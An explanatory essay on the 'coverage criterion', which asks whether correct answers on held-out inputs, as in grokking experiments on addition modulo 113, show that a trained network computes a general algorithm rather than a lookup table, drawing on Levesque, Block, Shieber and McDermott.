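# Right answers on untrained inputs as the test of a general algorithm

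## The criterion and the terms it needs

A trained neural network may compute right answers by a general procedure, as a person who has learned to add does, or it may only return answers that training stored in it. The coverage criterion is one proposed way to tell the two apart. Under this criterion, a procedure is a general algorithm if it gives right answers on inputs absent from its training. Some critics reply that only the process inside the system can settle the question. Others hold that the verdict depends on which inputs an evaluator tries.

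### Addition modulo 113

Much of the research on this question uses a task small enough to check in full. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, each with exactly one right answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on a random 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, used the same split, with 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 held out.

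Consider two procedures that both answer all 3,830 training pairs correctly. One is a table that stores only those pairs and their sums. The other adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. Suppose (100, 50) is one of the held-out pairs. The adding procedure returns 37, using the same steps as for any other pair. The table has no entry for (100, 50), so its output depends on how its builder chose to handle missing entries.

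Janati and colleagues built such a table as a control for their experiments. For a stored pair, it gives the right sum a score of one and the other 112 candidates zero. For any other pair, all 113 candidates score zero, and a fixed rule breaks the tie in favor of the smallest number, so the table outputs 0. On five different random divisions of the pairs, it got 79, 68, 79, 81 and 77 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right. These are the held-out pairs whose sum is 0, such as (56, 57) when that pair is held out. Breaking ties at random would do about as well, since on average one guess in 113, or roughly 0.9%, is right.

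Both procedures score 100% on the training pairs, so training accuracy cannot show which one a trained network resembles. Their scores on the held-out pairs differ sharply. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained reached nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training data, long after it had fitted the training pairs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time.

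The network in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* was also trained on 30% of the pairs, and it reached zero error on the other 70% after around 4,000 passes. Under the coverage criterion, both networks count as general algorithms for addition modulo 113.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes the transformer's progress as a transition from rote memorization to principled understanding. That description draws on the network's mechanism as well as its held-out score. A mechanism is the parts of a system and the causal relations among them that turn inputs into outputs. Nanda and colleagues examined the network's mechanism and found that it converts each number into a rotation about a circle, combines the two rotations, and reads off the sum. Much of the dispute is about whether this further evidence is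 needed to conclude that a network has learned a general algorithm.

### Defining the terms

The *target function* is the rule that specifies the right output for each input. Here it is f(a, b) = (a + b) mod 113. The training pairs alone do not determine it. Each of the 8,939 remaining pairs could have any of 113 answers, so 113 to the power 8,939 different functions agree with addition on every training pair. The table with blanks computes one of them. Whether an answer on a held-out pair is right therefore depends on the target function that someone has specified.

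The *domain* is the full set of inputs on which the evaluator requires the procedure to be right, in this case all 12,769 pairs. The pair (120, 5) lies outside it, and a network may have no way to receive such a pair. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), for example, encodes each number by switching on one of 113 positions, one for each value the number can take, so no position represents 120.

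An *untrained input* is an input in the domain that was not in the training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* calls the domain Ω and the training set S, so the untrained inputs are those in Ω but not in S.

A *held-out test* is a test on untrained inputs drawn in the same way as the training examples. Since the training pairs are a random sample of the domain, the leftover pairs are a random sample too. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a change in the kind of input therefore cannot explain why a model fits the training pairs but fails on the others. The example is also unusual in having only 12,769 pairs, so an evaluator can test every untrained input. A held-out test for photographs or English sentences can only sample them.

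A *lookup table* is a procedure that stores a separate entry for each input it can answer. The table described above has 3,830 entries. A complete table would have the right entry for each of the 12,769 pairs.

The *coverage set* of a procedure contains the inputs in the domain that the procedure answers correctly. If P is the procedure and X the domain, the coverage set is

C = {x in X : P(x) = f(x)}.

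For the adding procedure, C is the whole domain. For the table on the first of the five divisions, C contains the 3,830 stored pairs and the 79 lucky ones, 3,909 in all.

A *test distribution* gives the probability that an evaluator draws each possible test input, and the *coverage score* is the share of test inputs answered correctly under a stated test distribution. If q(x) is the probability of drawing input x, the expected score is the sum of q(x) over all x in C. The score therefore depends on the test distribution, but the coverage set does not. The table scores 0.9% if the evaluator draws evenly from the held-out pairs, 30.6% if the evaluator draws evenly from the whole domain, and 100% if the evaluator draws only from the training pairs, with the same coverage set in all three cases. The adding procedure scores 100% under any test distribution, which is one reason the example seems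 so clear-cut. The choice of distribution matters for procedures that cover only part of the domain.

### Generality before machine learning

The idea that an algorithm must work on more than a few fixed cases is much older than trained networks. In *The theory of algorithms*, the Soviet mathematician Markov (1954) listed three features of an algorithm in the usual mathematical sense. Definiteness means that the instructions are precise and leave nothing to arbitrary choice. Generality means that the initial data may vary "within given limits". Conclusiveness means that the algorithm aims at a desired result and reaches it when the initial data are suitable. He acknowledged that this description was not mathematically precise, and devoted the monograph to a formal replacement.

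The typical example in the English translation, Markov (1958), *The Theory of Algorithms*, is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two natural numbers. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the last divisor by the last remainder until a division comes out exact. The final divisor is the answer. For 48 and 18, the successive remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6. The initial data can be any pair of natural numbers, so no finite table could cover them all, whereas one could cover the 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113.

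Markov's limits correspond closely to what the definitions above call the domain. They are stated in advance, without reference to training. Anyone can read Euclid's method and prove that it works for every pair, so it makes little sense to ask which pairs it has already been used on. A trained network, by contrast, is a large collection of numerical weights with no written prescription, and it might answer the training examples correctly because it has stored the answers. The machine-learning version of the idea therefore divides the domain into trained and untrained inputs and counts only right answers on the untrained ones as evidence of a general algorithm.

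A second difference is that the coverage criterion requires only right answers on untrained inputs. For Markov, generality was one of three marks of an algorithm, and a procedure also had to be a definite prescription.

No single author appears to have originated this version. *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, by Denker, Schwartz and colleagues, offered definitions of memorization, generalization and rule extraction for layered networks in 1987. In 1998 the cognitive scientist Elman treated the central idea as widely shared in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. In what he called "the usually understood sense", the domain is fixed beforehand, and a network generalizes when it produces the correct output for an input it had not seen in training.

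Elman spelled this out because the psychologist Gary Marcus had claimed that the networks of the day could not generalize "outside the training space". That phrase can refer to a new input within the agreed domain, or to an input described by features that the network has never had to handle. In the running example, (100, 50) is new in the first way and (120, 5) in the second. Elman was not troubled by failures of the second kind, and compared them to humans' inability to see infrared light.

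Zhao writes in a recent passage that a model which has learned the rule must also work on examples never shown in training. This is similar to the coverage criterion, but it only makes success on untrained inputs necessary for having the rule. The criterion treats that success as sufficient for counting as a general algorithm, so one can accept Zhao's statement and still reject the criterion.

### Two counterfactuals

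The phrase "inputs absent from its training" can suggest either of two what-if questions, which are easily confused. The first is what the same trained system would return for a different input. For example, what does the network trained on these 3,830 pairs return for (100, 50)? The second is whether a network that answers a training pair correctly would still have done so if that pair had been left out of its training.

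The coverage criterion uses the first question, which concerns one system with its weights fixed. Fixing the weights matters because a verdict on a network may no longer hold after further training. In one run that Janati and colleagues analyzed, a network answered 8,600 of the 8,939 held-out pairs correctly. After one more training update, it answered 79 correctly, no better than the table.

The second question underlies a measure called counterfactual memorization, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman on memorized labels. Let A be a training method, S a random subset of the available examples, A(S) the model that results from training on S, and M(A(S), x) that model's performance on example x. Then

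mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over subsets that contain x − average of M(A(S), x) over subsets that do not.

A large value means that good performance on x depends on having trained on x. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. They then compared the models trained on a given document with those that were not. The measure is still in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates its definition.

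The two questions can have different answers. The table answers 0 when it has no entry. For (100, 50), performance is 1 when the pair is stored and 0 when it is not, so mem is 1. For (56, 57), the right answer is 0, so the table is correct either way and mem is 0. A training method that always produced a true adding procedure would also have a mem of 0 for that pair. A procedure can therefore have low counterfactual memorization of an input and still fail on nearly everything outside its training set. Similarly, in real text, Zhang and colleagues found values of only about 0.036 for two nearly identical stock-option notices. Leaving out one such notice changes little when close copies remain in the training data, so the low value doesn't show whether the model has a rule for writing them.

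The measure also averages over many trained models, so it describes a training method applied to a dataset. Networks trained the same way can differ a great deal. In one setting tried by Janati and colleagues, two of five runs reached a sustained 95% on the held-out pairs and three never did. Finding out whether a particular network is a general algorithm requires testing that network on new inputs.

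### What remains in dispute

Even with the terms defined, the criterion leaves three questions open. Should the test count only untrained inputs drawn in the same way as the training examples, or also inputs that differ from them systematically? Is coverage a property of the mechanism, or of the test distribution that an evaluator happened to choose? How should an evaluator grade a procedure that answers only some untrained inputs correctly?

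## The view that right answers on new inputs are enough

The main argument for the coverage criterion is that a lookup table grows with the number of inputs it answers, whereas the same few instructions for adding work for a hundred sums or a trillion. If a system gives right answers to more inputs than it has room to store, it cannot be a table, and some part of it must be working the answers out. An evaluator who knows how much the system can store can therefore rule out a table without looking inside.

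### The Summation Room

A thought experiment about addition shows how quickly a table becomes impossible. Levesque (2009) proposed it in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* as a response to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese replies to Chinese messages by following a book. Searle held that the man would still not know Chinese if he memorized the book, so the right behavior does not prove understanding. Levesque objected that this depends on what the book contains. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, so he used a simpler task, addition.

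In the Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must give their sum. The person uses Book A, a lookup table with ten billion chapters, one for each ten-digit number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and continues through the list to an entry that gives the sum. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding, and would not be even after memorizing Book A.

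Book A cannot exist. Each of the 20 numbers on a list has 10^10 possible values, so there are (10^10)^20 = 10^200 possible lists, and each needs an entry. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, though the usual estimate is nearer 10^80. Even at the higher figure, every atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. If each list were sorted first, so that one entry covered every ordering, the book would still need about 4 × 10^181 entries. A partial book would not help. Levesque took 10^20 numbers to be the most that engineers could store in 2009, and the chance that a random list is among 10^20 stored ones is 1 in 10^180.

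Book B is closer to a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and a procedure for adding one digit to a three-digit running total. To add 7 to 058, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and writes down the 5, then looks up the carried 1 with the 5 of 058, finds 06, and ends with 065. Following further instructions, the person goes down each column of twenty digits in this way, starting with the rightmost column and moving left, and carries what is left over. Levesque holds that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add such lists, even without realizing that the symbols stand for numbers.

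Two more books vary how much the person looks up.

| Book | Stored sums | Number of entries | Levesque's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every list of twenty ten-digit numbers | 10^200 | Not adding, but the book cannot exist |
| B | Pairs of one-digit numbers | 100 | Adding |
| D | Pairs of two-digit numbers | 10,000 | Adding, in base 100 |
| C | Pairs of ten-digit numbers | 10^20 | Adding, in base 10^10 |

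If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person could look up the answer in Book C's enormous table in a single step, and Levesque says that this person would not know how to add. The larger task uses the same table but raises the number of inputs the person has to get right from 10^20 to 10^200, and only the larger task forces the person to combine stored sums. Levesque also thinks it matters how easily a procedure extends. Book B needs perhaps one more page to cover lists of any length, whereas Book A has a fixed number of pages and cannot be adapted.

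He concludes that no physically possible book could produce these sums without teaching its reader to add, and that conversation in Chinese, which is far more complex, cannot be easier to fake. He judges, but does not prove, that a book that isn't a table of answers must teach addition. He reasons that when the answers do not fit in memory, the only option left is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. In his view, any procedure that does this without outside help counts as addition, however strange it looks. He compares it to a multiplication method from 1962 that looks little like the school method but is still multiplication. It needs on the order of n^1.585 operations for two n-digit numbers, where the school method needs n^2. By this standard, the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in their network are no reason to deny that it adds.

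### How long a table has to be

The Summation Room relies on a number so large that nobody needs to calculate carefully. For smaller cases, the online post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* derives a bound on how short a lookup table could be if it gave the same answers as a black box. In this setup, the box has answered a certain number of inputs correctly, and an evaluator knows the length in bits of the program inside it.

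The post counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of each input and each output and searches for the matching entry. Let m be the number of stored items, so that m/2 are inputs and m/2 are outputs. The same string can appear more than once, for example when two inputs share an output. Let N be the number of different strings and n_i the number of times string i appears, so that the n_i add up to m. The table may replace string i with a shorter codeword of l_i bits. The stored part then has length

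L = Σ n_i l_i,

where the sum runs over the N different strings.

The codewords cannot all be short, because the program has to know where one ends and the next begins. Any code with this property satisfies the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1.

The codewords 0, 10 and 11, for instance, give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 and leave no room for a fourth. The shortest table uses up the whole allowance, since any slack would permit a shorter codeword. The problem is therefore to minimize L while keeping the sum equal to 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives, for some constant λ and every i,

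n_i = λ ln(2) 2^(−l_i).

Adding these equations together gives m on the left and λ ln(2) on the right, because the powers of 2 sum to 1. Substituting m for λ ln(2) gives n_i = m 2^(−l_i), so l_i = log2(m/n_i). The smallest table has length

L_min = Σ n_i log2(m/n_i).

Strings that appear often get short codewords, as in data compression. A real table would be longer than L_min, because the formula leaves out the instructions for searching and decoding and allows fractional codeword lengths. So a program shorter than L_min cannot be a table of this kind.

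The post's example is a program of one million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. The evaluator avoids inputs that already end in a thousand zeros, so that all inputs and outputs are different. Every n_i is then 1, and L_min is m log2(m), which reaches one million when m is about 63,000. Half of these items are inputs, so about 31,500 correct answers are enough to show that the program is not a table.

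### Ways around the bound

One weakness is that the formula includes the bits needed to store the inputs, which a table may not have to store. If the inputs follow a simple order, such as the pairs from (0, 0) to (112, 112), an entry's position identifies its input. Applying the same derivation to k outputs alone gives Σ n_i log2(k/n_i), where n_i now counts only outputs. If the evaluator's strings also follow such an order, the million-bit program needs about 63,000 correct answers instead of 31,500.

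The difference is larger when many inputs share an output. For a complete table of addition modulo 113, the post's formula gives about 287,000 bits, but the outputs alone fit in about 87,000. An outputs-only table needs at most one bit per tested input for a yes-or-no function, and none for a function with only one output. For a related reason, the post recommends testing inputs with diverse outputs. The post's bound holds for tables as the post defines them, but an evaluator who wants to exclude outputs-only tables has to use the size of the outputs alone.

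A commenter on the post also suggested that the program could shorten its index before looking anything up, by taking a remainder or applying a hash function, which converts long strings into short addresses. Many inputs would then share one entry. The reply gives the example of squaring the last digit of a number. A program can calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a table of ten entries, and it will pass any number of tests. According to the reply, this program is more than a table because the calculation captures something about the function.

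This seems right, since two inputs can share an entry only if they have the same right answer. For addition modulo 113, a program can calculate a + b and look up the remainder in a table of 225 entries. A table indexed by a alone would give the same answer for (100, 50) and (100, 51), which have different right answers. An arbitrary hash would constantly cause such clashes, so any shortcut that avoids them has to reflect the structure of the target function. The remaining objection is that a program can pass the test and still contain a table. To exclude tables even as parts, the evaluator can rely only on the number of different outputs, as both sides of the exchange agreed. For addition modulo 113, that number is just 113. But Book B also contains a table, and few people would say that it fails to teach addition.

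More seriously, the bound cannot show that a program computes the intended function, only that it is not a pure table. A program might add a thousand zeros to every string except those that begin with one particular pattern of 100 bits. The exception would make the program only slightly longer, and 31,500 tests would almost certainly include no string that begins with that pattern.

### Random tests

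Random testing narrows this gap. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) applied the size argument to the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He aimed the argument at a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length.

Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a judge samples k of them at random. By Shieber's formula, the chance that the machine does well in more than three quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16). For 1,000 conversations, this bound is about 1 in 10^27. A high score is therefore strong evidence about untried conversations. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* counts only the tested inputs in its bound, as if the table's builder had seen the test beforehand. To do this well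 on random tests, the builder would have to store answers for at least half of the domain.

Shieber then asks how long the conversations must be before no table could hold them all. He takes an estimate of 10^120 bits for the information capacity of the universe and raises it to 10^200 to be safe. At roughly one bit of information per character of English, the number of possible conversations exceeds that limit at about 670 characters, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

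This is probably the best argument for the criterion, because it links the system's size to its coverage of the whole domain. Shieber accepts that it is not a logical proof. It leaves a small chance of error and assumes that the machine obeys physical limits on storage. The argument also tolerates mistakes. Random tests would still be very unlikely to find the program's exception for one pattern of 100 bits.

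### Grokking

Experiments on trained networks usually apply the criterion by testing the network on held-out inputs. The clearest cases come from grokking, a delayed rise in held-out accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues saw in their network.

The name comes from *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the possible pairs and holding out the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. For most of the run it behaved like a lookup table of the training pairs, but by the end it answered nearly all the held-out pairs correctly.

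On some other tasks, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalization within their training budget, even with 95% of the pairs in the training set. They concluded that those networks had effectively memorized the examples.

The division network probably had room for a complete table, so the size argument does not explain why it is not one. A table for division modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and its outputs take up about 61,000 bits. The network had around 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), not counting those that encode the symbols. But training provided no answers for the 4,656 held-out pairs, and the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 97^4656. The network must have computed them from some relation to the training pairs. This is a separate argument for the criterion, and it depends on the inputs being untrained, whereas the size argument would work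 with any inputs.

A method can use a simple relation to get some new inputs right without being a general algorithm. For addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs in training, a lookup table that also checks the two numbers in reverse order would get about 30% of the held-out pairs right, because the reversed pair is in the training set about 30% of the time. This shortcut could therefore explain a score of 30%, but not one near 100%.

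Later work has combined the size argument with the held-out test. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, first measured how much small transformers can store by training them on random labels, which have no rule to discover. They found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. They then trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, again with half of the pairs. For division modulo 113, storing the training answers would take about 55,000 parameters at the measured rate. The smallest networks with near-perfect accuracy on both training and held-out pairs were slightly below this size. Storing a complete table would take about twice as many parameters, so these networks were apparently too small to hold one. The evidence is not conclusive, because 0.785 is what the networks achieved under one training method and not a proven maximum.

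Song and Ye also found that the delay in grokking is not essential. Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to memorize the training answers, yet they generalized immediately. The delay became consistent only around the size at which networks could memorize random labels about as fast as they could learn division. A network large enough to store a lookup table may therefore never build one. The coverage criterion gives the same result whether generalization comes early or late.

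*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test, with 960 training runs. Most were on addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs in training, and Hampton and colleagues measured accuracy on every held-out pair. With a standard one-layer transformer, only 8 of 25 runs exceeded 95% accuracy within 50,000 passes through the training data. A modified design keeps the network's internal vectors at a fixed length and starts from sine and cosine features of the numbers. All 25 of its runs exceeded 95%, after 768 passes on average, and finished at almost exactly 100%.

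Ten runs of the modified design without the sine and cosine starting features also exceeded 95%, after 1,240 passes on average. This suggests that the design's success did not depend on the experimenters building in the solution, even though those features are close to what Nanda and colleagues found inside their network.

Like the run that Janati and colleagues analyzed, some networks in these experiments lost accuracy with further training. All 50 two-layer runs passed 95% accuracy, but 29 later fell to 95% or below at least once, and 43 of the 50 ended training above 95%. Hampton and colleagues also tried the modified design on other tasks. It passed 95% in only 1 of 10 runs on subtraction modulo 113 and in none of 10 on addition modulo 59.

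### What the size argument needs

To rule out a table by size, an evaluator needs a known limit on what the system can store and a domain too large to fit within that limit. In modular arithmetic, the domain is often too small. At the rate that Song and Ye measured, a network with about 111,000 parameters could store every answer for addition modulo 113. In the discussion of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, the defender of the bound conceded that a table that can cover every possible input differs little from another way of computing the function. That follows naturally from the view that right answers are enough, though not everyone would accept it.

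Language easily meets the second condition, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reasonable estimate for the first. The paper reports that transformers trained on random strings store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the size of a model's file greatly overstates what it can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. The paper mentions a model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, almost 2,000 times as much. Such a model cannot store a separate reply for every possible 140-word conversation, and it probably cannot even store its own training text word for word.

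These figures apply only to what a model stores in its parameters. Levesque would not let the person in the Summation Room phone a friend or use a calculator, because the answers could then come from somewhere else. A language model that can search the web or run other programs has similar outside help, and its parameter count does not limit what it can look up.

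## The view that the inner process decides

The size argument rules out a table only when the table is too big for the system to hold. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block asked what follows if the table does fit. He defended a doctrine he called psychologism, which holds that two systems could respond identically to every possible input, yet only one of them might be intelligent, because they process the inputs differently. If the same is true of algorithms, right answers alone cannot show whether a system has a general one.

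### A machine that stores conversations

Block begins by giving his opponents the best definition he can. He does not want the verdict to depend on a human judge, because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program, which picked out keywords and replied with stock questions, did remarkably well in short conversations. Block therefore supposes that someone has defined a sensible reply, and he defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of verbal inputs, "whatever they may be". The replies a system would have given to questions nobody asked count as much as its actual replies. The word "capacity" covers people who could answer but are paralyzed, or who prefer to look stupid.

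He then describes a machine that meets the definition. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many hour-long conversations. A large team of programmers could in principle write down every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

The machine stores their list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

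The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it has the capacity that the definition requires. Yet Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its replies.

Block supports this with the story of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are not evidence of his intelligence. In a note, Block adds that the machine's real fault is its elementary processing rather than the copying. It would be just as unintelligent if it and its list had come about by a cosmic accident, with no clever programmers to copy.

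Block claims only that at least one kind of inner process rules out intelligence. He does not require intelligent systems to work as humans do, and allows that Martians with very different inner processes could be intelligent. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits he cannot say much about what that richness is.

### The complete table

Block's argument about intelligence also applies to algorithms if a right answer replaces a sensible reply, the domain replaces the set of possible conversations, and a complete table replaces the machine. For addition modulo 113, someone could write out all 12,769 sums by hand and have a computer look them up. The table has had no training, so every input is untrained, and it answers all of them correctly. Its coverage set is the whole domain, as is the adding procedure's, so by the coverage criterion it is a general algorithm.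 Anyone who denies that a complete table is a general algorithm has to give up the claim that coverage is sufficient.

This argument is stronger than Block's in one way, because anyone could build a complete table of sums modulo 113, whereas his conversation machine could probably never exist. But his verdict was easier to accept, since few people would call his machine intelligent. Looking up an entry in the table, by contrast, is a definite procedure that always ends with the right answer. Within its domain, the complete table arguably has all three of Markov's marks of an algorithm.

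A defender of the inner-process view therefore needs a reason to exclude the table. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson observed that a person who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. That is plausible, but it is about a person's understanding, and an algorithm doesn't have to understand anything.

A better reason is that the entries in a table are independent of one another. Changing the entry for (100, 50) from 37 to 38 leaves the other 12,768 answers the same, but changing the adding procedure to subtract 112 instead of 113 makes 6,328 answers wrong. On this account, a procedure is general when its answers to many inputs depend on the same steps. The adding procedure is therefore general and the complete table is not, even though they give the same answer to every input.

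### Training on every input

The criterion has a different problem with a network that is trained on all 12,769 pairs and answers them all correctly. No untrained inputs remain to test. The network gets all its untrained inputs right only because it has none, and the same would be true of a network that had stored each sum separately, so the criterion can't be used to tell whether either network has learned a general algorithm.

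Holding out a single pair would hardly help, because a lookup table that guessed the missing answer would be right one time in 113. The evaluator also cannot test larger numbers if the network has only 113 input positions. The evaluator could train a new network on 30% of the pairs and test it on the rest, but the result would apply only to that network.

Yet the question seems to have an answer, since the network might contain either the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found or something close to a table. This case is perhaps a bigger problem for the criterion than the complete table, because it doesn't depend on intuitions about tables. A defender can correctly reply that a sufficient condition need not decide every case, but then the criterion can't be a full account of what a general algorithm is.

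### Is the fault in the behavior?

Some of Block's critics agree that his machine lacks intelligence but reject his explanation. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior is at fault, not its inner processes. On this view, the example supports a form of behaviorism. Ben-Yami cites Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

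One difference in behavior is that the machine cannot reply once its stored conversations run out. Block anticipated this point and replied that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. An opponent might answer that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never lost interest. Block responded that this answer already separates a person's language-processing mechanism from memory and motivation, so it relies on claims about what is inside the person.

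Behavior can distinguish some algorithms from lookup tables. For example, a list of twenty-one numbers would reveal the table in Levesque's Summation Room. But addition modulo 113 has no larger domain to test. A complete table and the adding procedure give the same answer for every pair, so distinguishing them requires evidence other than their answers.

### Turning a program into a table

A more radical reply is that Block's machine might be intelligent after all. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, first asks what such a program would have to be. It would need to be exhaustive, because a chatbot with a bag of tricks does not come close to passing. Even with messages of at most 500 characters, built mainly from the 10,000 most common words, McDermott estimates that a judge could type about 3.3 × 10^367 different messages in a single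 turn. Over 50 exchanges, the paper puts the size of the table at about 10^17,500 entries. (Multiplying 367 by 50 gives an exponent of 18,350, but either number is far beyond anything physical.)

McDermott also objects to having a team of programmers write the table. If people imagined every reply in advance, the judge would in effect be talking to them after a delay. McDermott therefore proposes that an ordinary program produce the table instead.

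Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It runs in a loop, reading each message, updating its stored beliefs and replying. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often "unroll" a loop by writing out several passes one after another. The test lasts only an hour, which limits the number of passes, so a compiler could unroll the whole loop. It could then add a branch for every message the judge might send and work out each reply beforehand. The result would be a huge tree of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. None of these changes affects what the program says, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent.

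The same process can turn the adding procedure into the complete table in two steps. The first step replaces the procedure with 113 separate ones, one for each value of a, so that the procedure for a = 100 always adds 100 to b and then reduces the total. The second step replaces each of these with 113 stored answers. Neither step changes any answer.

However, each instruction now covers fewer pairs. At the start, one instruction to add covered all 12,769 pairs. After the first step, each such instruction covered 113, and in the table each entry covers one. Something can be lost without a sharp boundary, just as a heap of sand can disappear one grain at a time. The argument also depends on the table's history, and Block could point out that an identical table might have come about by accident. McDermott concludes, fairly cautiously, that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that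 the table program is intelligent. For algorithms, the argument is good evidence that the line between a table and a general procedure is gradual, but the two extremes still differ.

### Physical limits

Shieber (2007) makes a third reply in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He grants that Block is "right in principle", because a machine that memorizes every conversation is conceivable. He then adds to the definition the condition that the system must have the capacity to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. His argument from random tests and limited storage then applies if the conversation is long enough.

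Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long is enough. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, speech carries about 16.7 bits per second. The number of possible conversations of t seconds is therefore about 2^(16.7t), and a memorizing machine needs at least one bit for each. If S is its storage in bits, the longest test it can pass is

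t = log2(S) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first assumes a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every cube one Planck length (about 1.6 × 10^−35 meters) on a side. This machine could manage about 37 seconds. But signals cannot travel faster than light, so most of that store would be too far away to use in time, and the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, the limit is under 6 seconds. Better hardware makes little difference, because doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds.

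Block had already estimated that his machine would have to store about 10^1500 conversations for an hour's test. He replied that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every logically possible case, including a universe where matter is infinitely divisible and a head-sized machine could store the whole list. He also argued that a ban on exponential storage is a condition on how the system works, so anyone who adds it has conceded psychologism.

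Shieber accepts that the condition for intelligence concerns the inner process, but holds that a test of behavior can show that the condition is met. This is compatible with Block's position. Block is right that the capacity to respond sensibly does not define intelligence, but in the actual universe a long enough test excludes Block's machine, as Shieber argues.

### Coverage as evidence

The coverage criterion can survive Block's argument in the same way, if its defenders offer it as evidence and not as a definition. Shieber illustrates the difference by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A bad cold has a hidden cause, so a child can fake the symptoms to stay home from school. Nobody can fake fluent Italian for an hour, because speaking it fluently is all there is to being fluent. The ability to add modulo 113 is like fluency in Italian, and a system that gives all the right answers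 has it. Adding by a general procedure is more like having a cold, since right answers are evidence of the procedure but can be produced without it.

The strength of the evidence depends on what else the evaluator knows. The size argument works only if storage is limited, and a held-out test works only if there is a record of the training. An evaluator might find a device that gives every sum modulo 113 correctly, but has plenty of storage and comes with no record of how it was built. The perfect score then gives no reason to think the device uses an adding procedure rather than a table.

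If coverage is evidence that a system has a general algorithm, then having one must be something more than coverage. Defenders of the criterion who make this retreat need to explain what that something is.

### Algorithms that give wrong answers

The criterion makes coverage sufficient for a general algorithm but leaves open whether it is necessary. People often treat a low score as a sign that no general algorithm is present, as Power and colleagues did. A few small changes to the adding procedure suggest that this inference is risky.

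| Procedure | Right answers out of 12,769 |
|---|---|
| Add, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more | 12,769 |
| The same, but subtract only if the total is more than 113 | 12,657 |
| The same as the first, but subtract 112 instead of 113 | 6,441 |
| Add correctly modulo 113, then add 1 modulo 113 | 0 |
| Subtract b from a modulo 113 | 113 |
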